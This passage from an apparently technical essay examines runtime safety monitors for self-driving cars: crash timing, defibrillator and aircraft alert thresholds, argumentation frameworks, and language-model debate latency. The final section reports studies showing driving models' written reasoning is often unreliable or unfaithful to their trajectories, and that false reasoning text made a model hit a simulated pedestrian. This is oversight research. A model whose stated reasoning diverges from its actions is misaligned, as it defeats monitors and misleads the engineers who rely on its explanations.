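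Braking at once could still have reduced the impact speed. A rough calculation suggests that if the system had used its full permitted braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at about 50 km/h instead of 63 km/h. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed (20 m/s³), the speed would have been about 35 km/h. Slowing down would also have given her more time to move out of the car's path.

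Volvo simulated what the car's own emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not deactivated it. The braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at up to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and had also changed other parts of the system. The result suggests that the suppression was unnecessary under those conditions, but does not show how often the newer system would have braked needlessly at 72 km/h.

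### When a longer wait is safer

An implantable defibrillator also has to decide whether to act at once or wait. It monitors the heart's rhythm and treats a dangerously fast one with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. Some fast rhythms are not dangerous, and some dangerous ones stop by themselves. Unlike with a piece of concrete in the road, waiting can therefore make action unnecessary.

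In 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial with 1,500 patients who had a high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers randomly assigned each patient's device to one of three settings:

- The conventional setting started treatment after 2.5 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, and after 1 second at higher rates.
- The high-rate setting treated only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds.
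- The delayed setting waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249 and 2.5 seconds at higher rates.

Over an average of 1.4 years, the risk of a first inappropriate treatment was 79% lower with the high-rate setting than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed setting. The risk of death was 55% lower with the high-rate setting and 44% lower with the delayed setting. The 44% difference could be due to chance, because BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) gives a 95% confidence interval from 70% lower to 2% higher. The rate of fainting, a danger of waiting too long, did not differ between the groups.

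The devices also gave fewer appropriate treatments. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop without treatment. It says the results suggest hypotheses that need further study, and raises the possibility that the pacing bursts themselves do harm. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (Kutyifa, Olshansky and colleagues, 2014) still described the cause of the lower mortality as not fully evaluated. The evidence that longer waits and higher thresholds prevent unnecessary treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of the lower mortality.

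In *AHA*, a news report on the trial, Stuart quotes an accompanying editorial by Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic. Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating, and accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. In a 2015 expert consensus statement, four heart-rhythm societies recommended similar settings for such patients. Devices should wait 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 heartbeats, before treating, and the lowest heart rate they treat should be between 185 and 200 beats per minute.

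The defibrillator's delayed setting used a shorter wait for faster heart rates. Uber's test car in Tempe suppressed braking for one second regardless of speed and distance, although a car at 72 km/h travels 20 m in that time.

### How aircraft systems choose the moment

How long an aircraft's collision-avoidance system can wait before acting depends on whether the pilot or the system carries out the manoeuvre. Auto GCAS flies the recovery itself, so it doesn't have to leave time for a pilot to respond. It can wait until the last 1.5 seconds, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

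The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which airliners carry, has to warn earlier than an automatic system would because the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. It estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest and, normally when 15 to 35 seconds remain, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The threshold is shorter at low altitude, where aircraft often fly closer together and a longer threshold would cause more needless alerts.

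TCAS II assumes that a pilot starts responding within 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of gravity. If the system later reverses or strengthens the instruction, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds. If an aircraft in level flight is told to climb 15 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft, and the pilot responds after 5 seconds and climbs at the usual 1,500 feet per minute, it gains about 64 m by the closest approach. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it gains about 26 m. An automatic system that responded immediately could wait until 10 seconds before the closest approach and still gain 64 m.

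ACAS X, the newer family of systems designed to replace TCAS II, comes closer to the rule for the value of computation. Its designers assign penalties to near-collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. Long before the flight, a computer works backwards from the point where the aircraft are closest and calculates the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation, using a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. Not alerting yet is also an option, and its expected penalty takes into account that the system can still alert a second later. In flight, the system estimates the current situation about once a second and looks up the option with the lowest expected penalty.

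### When the probabilities and costs are unknown

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how likely an unfamiliar object is to be dangerous, or how well a check will work on it. ACAS X can draw on extensive records of how aircraft fly, but a monitor for unfamiliar objects handles the cases with the fewest such records.

Horvitz and colleagues assume that, if a program knows only the bounds on a probability, every value between them is equally likely. With no information, the bounds are 0 and 1 and the average is 50%. A monitor that followed this assumption would brake for every object it could not identify, since 50% is far above the 4.8% threshold.

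Records of similar cases can give a better estimate. Even if a particular object is new, a fleet operator can count how often unidentified objects in the lane turned out to be dangerous. If 1 in 200 did, the expected loss is 0.5 for driving on without a check, 1.5 with the fast check and 0.26 with the slow one. At that probability, the fast check is worse than no check because nearly all of its alarms are false.

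A rough estimate is often enough. The table shows how the comparison changes with the probability of a hazard, using the same costs and accuracies as before. The last two columns give the share of overruns at which the slow check stops being better than the best alternative.

| Probability of a hazard | Best alternative to the slow check | Limit if the car drives on after an overrun | Limit if it brakes |
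|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fast check (loss 1.9) | 33% | 35% |
| 20% | Fast check (loss 3.2) | 12.5% | 75% |
| 50% | Brake at once (loss 2.5) | 1.8% | None |

If the car brakes when a check overruns, a slow check that overruns in 10% of cases is the best choice in all three rows, so the designer does not need to know which row applies. If the car drives on instead, the same check is the wrong choice in the 50% row. Braking by default therefore also makes the design less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

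The size of the losses can matter more than the probability of a hazard. Suppose a miss counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, which may be more realistic if it could kill someone. With a hazard probability of 20%, the expected loss is 6.2 with the slow check and 21.2 with the fast one, but only 4.0 for braking at once. Neither check is accurate enough to justify not braking. The slow check is better than braking at once only while the loss from a miss is less than about 127 times the loss from a needless stop. Someone has to choose that ratio, and a fixed rule such as "always brake for unidentified objects" implies a similar judgement.

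The accuracy of the check is also uncertain, because engineers measure it mostly on familiar objects. With the original costs and a probability of 20%, the slow check has to catch at least 81% of real hazards to be better than braking at once. Testing whether it meets this threshold is easier than measuring its exact rate. If the check catches about 95% of hazards in tests with deliberately unusual objects, it is worth using even if that figure is somewhat wrong. If it catches only about 80%, the car should brake at once. Engineers can also use test data to limit false alarms directly, as researchers have done with monitors for robots.

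None of these calculations helps if the model behind them leaves out the hazard. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact in Tempe, Uber's system did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path. An expected-loss calculation based on those predictions would have given little reason to brake or check further. A distance check that treated any object near the lane as a possible obstacle, whatever its classification, would not have depended on those predictions.

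## Exchanging arguments between components in the time available

Suppose the car's camera software reports a pedestrian 30 m ahead, the radar reports nothing at that position, and the planner's trajectory continues straight on at 50 km/h. The monitor has 0.50 seconds to decide whether to brake. The reasons behind each report could improve its decision, but the components need time to produce those reasons and even more time to respond to each other's.

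### What a message can contain

The shortest message is a one-bit verdict, "brake" or "continue". A majority vote on the three verdicts would let the car drive on, because only the camera's verdict is "brake". This is a poor way to decide because the radar may have missed the pedestrian, and the planner has no sensor of its own, so its verdict adds no evidence. If the car braked whenever any one verdict was "brake", it would brake for every component's false alarms.

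A verdict with a confidence, such as "clear, 90% confident", lets the monitor weigh the reports, but it omits the sensor's miss rate, which can determine whether the car should brake. Suppose the camera's report alone makes a pedestrian 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the two sensors make mistakes independently and that the radar rarely reports an object where there is none. If the radar reports nothing and misses 1% of pedestrians at this distance, the odds fall to 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 4%. If it misses 40%, the odds fall only to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. With the losses assumed earlier, braking is worthwhile above 4.8%, so the car should drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

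When language models debate, an overconfident model can dominate the others. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for such debates, therefore caps each model's stated confidence at 0.8.

A structured claim has fixed fields for the conclusion and the evidence behind it. The radar could send "no echo", the position, the time of the measurement and its miss rate for pedestrians at that distance. The camera could send "pedestrian", the position and the number of images in which its software found one. The planner could send "continue" and the time of the object list it used. If that list is older than the camera's first detection, the monitor can ignore the planner's claim.

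Free text can express reasons that no designer foresaw, such as that the figure is a life-size photograph on the back of a van. But the sender needs a language model to write the text, and the monitor needs one to interpret it.

### Reasons in a common language

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), Leilani Gilpin's doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a system she designed in which vehicle subsystems exchange structured reasons. Each subsystem has a local monitor that judges whether the subsystem's output is reasonable and gives reasons in a symbolic language that all the subsystems share. A synthesizer combines the reasons into a tree of arguments, which engineers can search to find what supports a decision. When the reasons conflict, the synthesizer follows a priority order that puts safety above comfort and efficiency.

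In the conflict over the pedestrian, the camera's reason for braking concerns safety and the planner's reason for continuing concerns efficiency, so the camera's takes priority regardless of the planner's confidence level. Ranking safety above efficiency helps less when the camera and the radar conflict, because they differ on a fact rather than on priorities. To resolve this conflict, the synthesizer needs evidence such as the radar's miss rate.

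Gilpin applied the method to incorrect labels in driving data and to inconsistent subsystems in simulated driving scenarios. This tested whether the synthesizer can find and explain an error, but did not show that it could do so within 0.50 seconds on a car's computer.

### Messages about failures in Guardauto

*Guardauto* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler exchange and reports measured times for it. Guardauto splits Autoware into eight components and isolates each in its own container or virtual machine. Each component has a protection program that checks for unusual memory and processor use, unexpected processes and unusual requests to the operating system. When one component fails, those that depend on its output may seem to fail too, so the protection programs exchange messages to find the source before they restart anything.

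Each message contains a header with a sequence number and a time, the sender's number, one bit that shows whether the sender has detected a failure, and a list of failed components. A component that detects a failure enters a pending state and queries the components that supply its data to check whether they have failed. It waits while any of them is on its list. If the list is empty and the failure persists, it restarts or switches to a backup, then sends an all-clear to the components that depend on it.

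The researchers simulated failures with messages every 100 ms, and assumed that switching to a backup that was already running would take 650 ms. On average, a failed component took 893 ms to collect the messages, recover and send the all-clear. Each component that was affected by the failure but had not itself failed added another 296 ms. When sensor fusion failed and affected two more components, the system took 1.48 seconds to return to normal. A car at 50 km/h travels 20.5 m in that time. When four components failed and recovery had to happen in three successive stages, the system took 2.70 seconds.

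Sending the data takes very little of this time. In a separate test, Autoware's 136-byte position messages took an average of 0.61 ms to arrive with Guardauto running and 0.38 ms without it. The 296 ms delay is nearly three times the 100 ms interval between messages, so most of it is probably spent waiting. Cheng and colleagues note that faster message transmission would reduce the delay.

Even with faster messages, Guardauto would not settle the disagreement about the pedestrian. The camera and the radar are both running normally, so neither would report a failure. When a component has failed, the monitor doesn't need to know the source of the failure before it brakes, because the search can continue while the car slows down.

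### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist, proposed a general way to settle such disagreements in 1995. His argumentation frameworks consist of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The disagreement about the pedestrian could have four arguments:

- C, from the camera: there is a pedestrian ahead, so the car should brake.
- R, from the radar: there is no echo from that position, so the camera is wrong.
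- M, from stored test results: the radar misses many pedestrians at this distance, so the lack of an echo proves little.
- P, from the planner: the lane is clear, so the car can continue.

R attacks C, M attacks R, and C attacks P.

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. To find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, the monitor starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this until none are left to add. Here it accepts M first. M attacks R, the only attacker of C, so the monitor accepts C too. It rejects P because C attacks P, and the car brakes.

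Without M, the monitor would accept R, reject C and accept P, and the car would continue. A single missing argument reverses the decision, as a different miss rate did in the probability calculation.

Suppose P also attacks C, because the planner has tracked that part of the lane for a second and found it empty. C and P then attack each other, and the grounded extension contains only M. It supports neither braking nor continuing, so the monitor needs a rule for undecided cases, much like a timeout default.

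Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack one another, that together defend every member, and that cannot be enlarged without breaking these conditions. Here there are two, one with M and C and the other with M and P. The monitor could choose between them with a priority order like Gilpin's, which would favour braking.

The grounded extension takes little computation. For each argument, the monitor counts the attackers it has not yet rejected. When a count reaches zero, the monitor accepts that argument, rejects the arguments it attacks, and lowers the counts of the arguments that the rejected ones attack. It follows each attack at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks, and four of each take only a handful of steps.

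Preferred extensions can take far longer to compute than the grounded extension because there may be many of them. Ten separate pairs of arguments that attack each other produce 1,024 preferred extensions, and 20 pairs produce more than a million. The grounded extension, with a fixed rule for undecided cases, is therefore a better choice for a monitor with a deadline.

### An argument about 500 and 30 milliseconds

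A person or program still has to supply the arguments and attacks. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for this, but only while engineers are still writing a system's requirements, when there is no urgent deadline. It assigns each of five language models a different concern, such as safety or efficiency, and has them negotiate in pairs.

In one case, the models negotiated requirements for a self-driving car's perception system. The safety model proposed allowing 500 ms for sensor fusion so that two channels could verify the result. The efficiency model objected that fusion had to finish within the 30 ms planning cycle. The safety model then proposed a fast path of at most 30 ms for 95% of cases and a thorough path of up to 500 ms for anomalies. The efficiency model proposed that the fast path succeed in at least 99% of cases and that the thorough path run without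 holding up the planner. They agreed on a design that met these conditions and included a fallback.

ArgRE turned this negotiation into six arguments and seven attacks. The grounded extension, which is the set of accepted arguments, contains the final design, the efficiency model's agreement to it, and the original 500 ms proposal, which the safety model had already replaced. The original proposal is included because other arguments defeated both of its attackers and the final design did not attack it. A figure caption in the paper leaves it out of the accepted set, but the listed attacks restore it. ArgRE later merges it with the final design, so wrongly accepting it does no harm there, but in a moving car a missing attack could restore the argument for driving on.

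The written record is the main benefit. Three people gave ArgRE an average of 4.32 out of 5 for how well it justified its decisions, compared with 3.07 for a version without argumentation. They rated only 21 requirements in both versions, and they agreed only weakly with one another. In the driving case, ArgRE could trace only 19% of the accepted requirements all the way back to the original proposal.

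### How long text takes

If components exchange free text while the car is moving, writing it takes up most of the time. At 100 tokens per second, twice the speed assumed earlier, a language model takes 0.4 seconds to write a 40-token message, or about two short sentences. Suppose two models debate, one arguing for braking and one for continuing, and a third message gives the verdict.

When the debaters take turns, three rounds require six consecutive messages, plus the verdict. When both write at the same time, each round takes only as long as one message, but neither can answer the other until the next round.

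| Exchange | Messages one after another | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | Fits into 0.50 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds in turn, then a verdict | 7 | 2.8 s | 38.9 m | No |
| Three parallel rounds, then a verdict | 4 | 1.6 s | 22.2 m | No |
| One parallel round, then a verdict | 2 | 0.8 s | 11.1 m | No |
| A verdict alone | 1 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | Yes |

The turn-by-turn debate would finish after the car had reached the object. Only a verdict with no debate would fit in the time available, leaving 0.1 seconds for the model to process the images. At the earlier speed of 50 tokens per second, even that verdict would take 0.8 seconds.

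In 0.50 seconds, a model can write at most 50 tokens. One parallel round and a verdict would fit in that time if each message had at most 25 tokens, and three rounds in which the models take turns would fit if each message had at most seven. With 40-token messages, the models would have to write 160 tokens per second for one parallel round and 560 for three rounds of taking turns. These figures leave no time for reading images or other messages.

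Sun and colleagues point out that when debaters respond one at a time, the length of a debate grows in proportion to the number of debaters. With five debaters instead of two, the three rounds and the verdict would take 6.4 seconds if the debaters responded one at a time, but still 1.6 seconds if they responded in parallel. Running the debaters in parallel saves this time only if the models do not have to share a GPU.

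Adding debaters also gives each model more text to read. CortexDebate limits this by letting each model read only the answers that are likely to improve its own, which shortened the input by up to 71%. In tests on mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and long texts, it was more accurate than methods in which every model read all the answers. Leaving out messages can therefore save time without reducing accuracy, at least on written questions.

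### Measured debates

Debates between current models take longer than this calculation suggests. In *MADRA*, Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025) used a debate to decide whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Several models judge the instruction, and another model scores their arguments for logic, identification of risks, evidence and clarity. The judging models then revise their judgements. The debate ends when they agree, or with a majority vote if they still disagree after the last round.

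Debates on complex instructions used about 5,000 tokens and took 10 to 15 seconds on average. A car at 50 km/h would travel 139 to 208 m in that time. The researchers say the method is less suitable for highly reactive control and recommend it for infrequent, high-stakes decisions before the robot starts to act. For example, a robot can safely wait 15 seconds before using a microwave.

The debate was worthwhile for that purpose. With GPT-4o, it rejected 96.8% of unsafe instructions and 15.3% of safe ones, compared with 92.9% and 23.8% for a single model prompted to reason about safety. The tests used simulated homes described in text, so they provide little evidence about judging camera images from a moving car.

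In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) measured how much time a debate adds to a single answer. Two copies of the same model inferred details of products in an online shop, such as the neckline of a dress or the shape of a piece of jewellery, from a picture and a title. The copies answered separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and answered again.

| Model | Time for one answer | Time with one round of debate | Gain in accuracy |
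|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 2.32 s | 6.08 s | 4.47 points |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.29 s | 6.84 s | 4.61 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 s | 7.95 s | 1.74 points |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 4.32 s | 8.96 s | 1.38 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.16 s | 12.77 s | 0.99 points |
| GPT-o1 | 8.73 s | 19.21 s | 1.25 points |

The debate raised accuracy by 0.99 to 4.61 percentage points and multiplied the time by 1.78 to 2.62. These are older models, and newer ones may be faster, but even the quickest single answer took more than four times the monitor's allowance. The ratios are more likely than the times in seconds to apply to other models, because a second answer usually takes at least as long as the first. If a monitor's single verdict took 0.30 seconds, a debate would raise that to 0.53 to 0.79 seconds at the same ratios, which is too long.

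A vote can provide some of the same gain without a second round. When GPT-4o answered ten times and the most common answer won, its accuracy rose from 85.68% to 86.69%. One round of debate raised it to 87.42%. The vote therefore achieved more than half of debate's gain, and ten copies running in parallel could finish in about the time one takes. Additional rounds of debate did not help in a comparison of different numbers of rounds, where accuracy had fallen to 86.83% by the fifth, although another table in the paper gives 87.91% for five rounds.

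Debate can also introduce errors. When a stronger and a weaker model debated, the weaker one improved, but the stronger one often changed correct answers to wrong ones. In a car, a component could similarly withdraw a correct report of a pedestrian, so agreement between the components would not be enough to show that the lane is clear.

### Shorter exchanges

Several changes can reduce the time an exchange takes, and each limits what the components can express or answer.

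| Change | Time needed before the deadline | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | About 0.01 s to write a one-token code, plus reading the images | No field for an unforeseen reason |
| Arguments prepared in advance | A few comparisons | Covers only the situations that engineers expected |
| One parallel round only | 0.8 s with 40-token messages, 0.5 s with 25-token messages | Nobody can answer the replies |
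| Debate only on disagreement | 0.4 s if the models agree, at least 0.8 s if they do not | Slowest in the difficult cases |
| Review after the event | None | Cannot affect the present decision |

A fixed format saves the most time when a language model is one of the components. If the model chooses a code from a list, such as "pedestrian, partly hidden", it can answer with a single token instead of 40. But it still has to read the images. The small vision-language model timed earlier took 0.69 seconds to produce four short labels, so shorter messages alone may not be enough. Conventional perception software avoids this problem because it can fill in the fields directly from its results.

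Engineers can also write the arguments in advance. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes storing the possible causes of each event in a tree. Each cause has a condition that the system can test and a sentence that explains it. In their example, a driver has to stop before roadworks although the lane seems free. The system tests the conditions and finds that a car is coming the other way and that an emergency vehicle has registered to pass. The explanation can go to a person or to another subsystem.

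A similar tree for the camera and the radar could list the reasons why only one of them reports an object. The pedestrian may reflect radar weakly or stand outside the radar's field of view, or the camera's software may have found a person in only one image. The system can test each condition against stored values and send the number of the cause instead of a sentence. In Dung's terms, the tree supplies M, the argument about the radar's miss rate, in advance. Its weakness is that it may not cover an unfamiliar object. Blumreiter and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot immediately explain behaviour that is missing from the tree and has to add it for the next time.

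Limiting the debate to one round loses little accuracy in the product task, where most of the changes came in the first exchange. Huang and Caragea recommend one round of debate by default, with a second only if necessary.

Debating only when the models disagree lowers the average time but, as with early-exit networks, does little to help a monitor meet its deadline in difficult cases. In MADRA, the models agreed before any debate in 62% of cases, within one round in 77%, within two in 88% and within three in 95%. If each stage, including the initial answers, took 0.4 seconds and the car's models agreed at the same rates, the average would be 0.69 seconds. Only 62% of cases would finish within 0.50 seconds, and the rest would reach the timeout default. A slower car would have time for longer exchanges.

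New measurements may be more useful than a longer exchange. Debaters given the same image repeat the same evidence, whereas a camera that takes ten images a second provides four or five new ones in 0.50 seconds. The components could therefore send structured claims in every cycle, and the monitor could compute the grounded extension each time from those claims and the prepared arguments. If the result is undecided at the deadline, the car brakes. A language model can give a single verdict in parallel, and the monitor uses it only if it arrives in time.

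Longer debates can happen after the car has stopped or finished its trip. If the components record their claims with the time of each measurement, a debate like MADRA's can take 15 seconds or more to examine a disagreement that the monitor had to settle in half a second. Engineers can then check the result and add missing arguments and attacks to the stored set. They would also have to check whether the recorded reasons were the real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest training smaller, faster models on the records of debates, which could give a single quick verdict some of the benefit of a debate.

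## Whether a component's explanation can be relied on

Some driving models write a short explanation before each plan. Suppose the model in the car at 50 km/h plans to continue and writes that the road ahead is clear. A monitor can compare this claim with the radar or another sensor, and it can check whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre that the text describes. Both checks use part of the monitor's 0.50 seconds, so they are worthwhile only if they reveal dangers that the monitor would otherwise miss.

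### How often the reasoning is sound

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1. The researchers ran the model in a simulator, on scenes that NVIDIA's software had reconstructed from real drives.

Reasoning counted as reliable if the images supported its facts, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the facts. It was unreliable in 50 of the 150 pairs (33.3%), and 43 of those 50 failed on the facts. One unreliable explanation described keeping a distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. In another, the proposed manoeuvre was to move left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.

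The model's reasoning was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The model did worse when it had to infer where a lane led or whether a gap was free.

Even when the reasoning was reliable, 26 of the 100 trajectories did not carry out the manoeuvre it described. Seven of these 26 inconsistent trajectories (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). Inconsistency is therefore a warning sign, although most inconsistent trajectories were safe. The numbers are small enough that counting two of the seven as consistent would change the shares to 21% and 5%.

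One researcher labelled most of the pairs alone. A second independently labelled ten and agreed with the first on at least nine for each question, but the two agreed less often on a separate set of hazardous scenes. The researchers also chose the 150 pairs for variety, so these rates may not apply to ordinary driving.

### Comparing the words with the trajectory

A trajectory is a list of positions, while the text describes manoeuvres relative to lanes and other vehicles. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to compare the two.

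The rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to convert the text into manoeuvre labels. It derives similar labels from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature, then checks whether the two sets match. The ego-frame monitor instead gives the text and the trajectory to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. For this judge, the trajectory gives sideways movement only relative to the car's original heading. The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map.

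Lane position matters most on bends. In one case, the model planned to move slightly left around a rubbish bin on a road that curved right. The trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, so the ego-frame monitor raised an alarm. Relative to the lane, the car moved left, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it, so the lane-aware monitor accepted the plan.

The researchers compared the monitors by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of inconsistent trajectories that the monitor detects):

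F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor detected 21 of the 26 inconsistent trajectories and wrongly flagged four consistent ones. Its precision was 0.84, its recall 0.81 and its F1 score 0.82. The last three columns of the table are for the lane-aware monitor, except in the first row.

| Judge | F1, ego-frame | F1, lane-aware | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe) | Median time |
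|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rule-based monitor, F1 0.38) | – | – | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The lane position raised the F1 score for every judge, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. For comparison, the researchers tested a monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones. Reading the text therefore revealed some dangers that this simple check missed, but a better check of the trajectory might have found them too. On 15 unsafe trajectories from the hazardous scenes, each monitor with a judge flagged seven to ten, and the lane position gave no clear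 advantage.

Most of the judges are far too slow for the car. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds, during which the car travels 52 m. Jev is faster because it returns a probability for each score instead of writing text, and 95% of its verdicts took at most 0.16 seconds. It is the only judge shown to finish within 0.50 seconds, but it also raised the most false alarms. Its time includes connecting to a remote server but not preparing the lane data.

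Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms and, at ten plans per second, add only 0.1 seconds of delay. With Qwen as the judge, this raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether acting on these alarms makes driving safer.

### Whether the reasoning causes the action

A trajectory can match the model's stated reasoning even if the model chose it for another reason. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. On 200 driving scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards better outputs. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got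 worse.

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this in a simulator by replacing a driving model's written reasoning while keeping the images the same. On an empty road, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 m less than it did with its own text. When they reinserted the model's own text by the same method, its predictions did not change, so the method did not cause the shorter distance.

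ORION also reacted to new text, but not to its meaning. Texts written to make it brake did not make it brake more than usual, but one written to make it accelerate did make it brake more. The researchers then reused a text of ORION's own that had made the car brake. It shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 m, compared with 0.43 m for the same words in random order and 0.85 m for the word "depicts" repeated many times. Yet ORION's text usually matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo's did. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 m ahead, text and action matched 92% of the time for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo scored poorly partly because it slowed down early, while its text continued to call for braking. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and actions respond separately to the same images. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence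 that the reasoning causes the action.

If the reasoning does cause the action, a mistake in the text can be dangerous. In a simulator, the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a text stating that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. When the pedestrian stood in the centre, the car hit them in three of four trials. The car stopped every time when the model used its own text. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car, which is much easier to see. Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator, which probably made it rely more on the text, so the researchers treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

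In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or a change of brightness to images of 1,996 driving scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's outputs with those for the clean images. The trajectory shifted by an average of 21.8 m when at least one word of the explanation changed, and by 4.1 m when none did. Their formula combines the differences at all 64 points of the trajectory, so these averages correspond to roughly 2.7 m and 0.5 m at a typical point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between changed explanations and larger shifts as a correlation, since the degraded image may affect the text and the trajectory separately.

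They also tested using a change in the explanation as an alarm. It detected 65% of the shifts above 5 m, as calculated with the same formula, and went off in 10% of the other cases. But this alarm needs a clean version of the image, which a car in fog does not have. They suggest comparing explanations from consecutive images instead, but have not tested this. The model's statements that the lane was clear were also worded just as confidently when the images were poor, so a monitor can't rely on the wording to show doubt.

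Training can make the reasoning more consistent. Foutter and colleagues trained a small model to check each link in the chain from image to description, justification, decision and trajectory, then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories. When the researchers added hazards such as a falling cyclist to 66 images, the text and trajectory were both correct responses to the hazard in only 7.6% of cases. The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 was 4.6%, or about two fewer images. The researchers stress that a model can pass every check and still choose its action without relying on the text.

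### Correct and incorrect actions and explanations

Yu and colleagues' 150 pairs include every combination of sound or unsound reasoning with a safe or unsafe trajectory.

| | Safe trajectory | Unsafe trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reasoning | 91 | 9 |
| Unreliable reasoning | 42 | 8 |

When the reasoning is reliable and the trajectory is safe, any alarm that triggers braking is a false alarm. Even a perfect consistency check would flag 19 of these 91 pairs, because their trajectories differed harmlessly from the text. An inconsistency is therefore a better reason to request a new plan or slow down gently than to brake hard, if there is still time.

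A consistency check is most useful when reliable reasoning comes with an unsafe trajectory. If the text calls for yielding but the trajectory accelerates, the monitor can detect the conflict without determining which is right. Seven of the nine unsafe trajectories were inconsistent with the text. The other two followed the stated manoeuvre and were still unsafe, so the monitor would need to test the trajectory itself, such as with a distance check, to detect them.

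When the reasoning is wrong but the trajectory is safe, comparing the explanation with data from other sensors can expose the error. The radar could show that the vehicle "directly ahead" is in the next lane. Braking because of this error alone would be another false alarm, so the monitor should record the error and brake only if a check of the trajectory also finds a danger.

Errors are hardest to detect when the trajectory follows incorrect reasoning. If the explanation is that the road is clear and the car drives on towards a pedestrian, the explanation and the trajectory are consistent. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) describe a similar case in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev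 and colleagues suggest that an explanation on the dashboard could have alerted a passenger to the mistake. A monitor could find it much sooner by comparing the stated limit with the one on a map.

Yu and colleagues tested the consistency monitors only on pairs whose reasoning people had already judged reliable, including the pairs from hazardous scenes. On the road, nobody would have checked the reasoning first, so the monitor would have to do so.

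### Explanations worth the time

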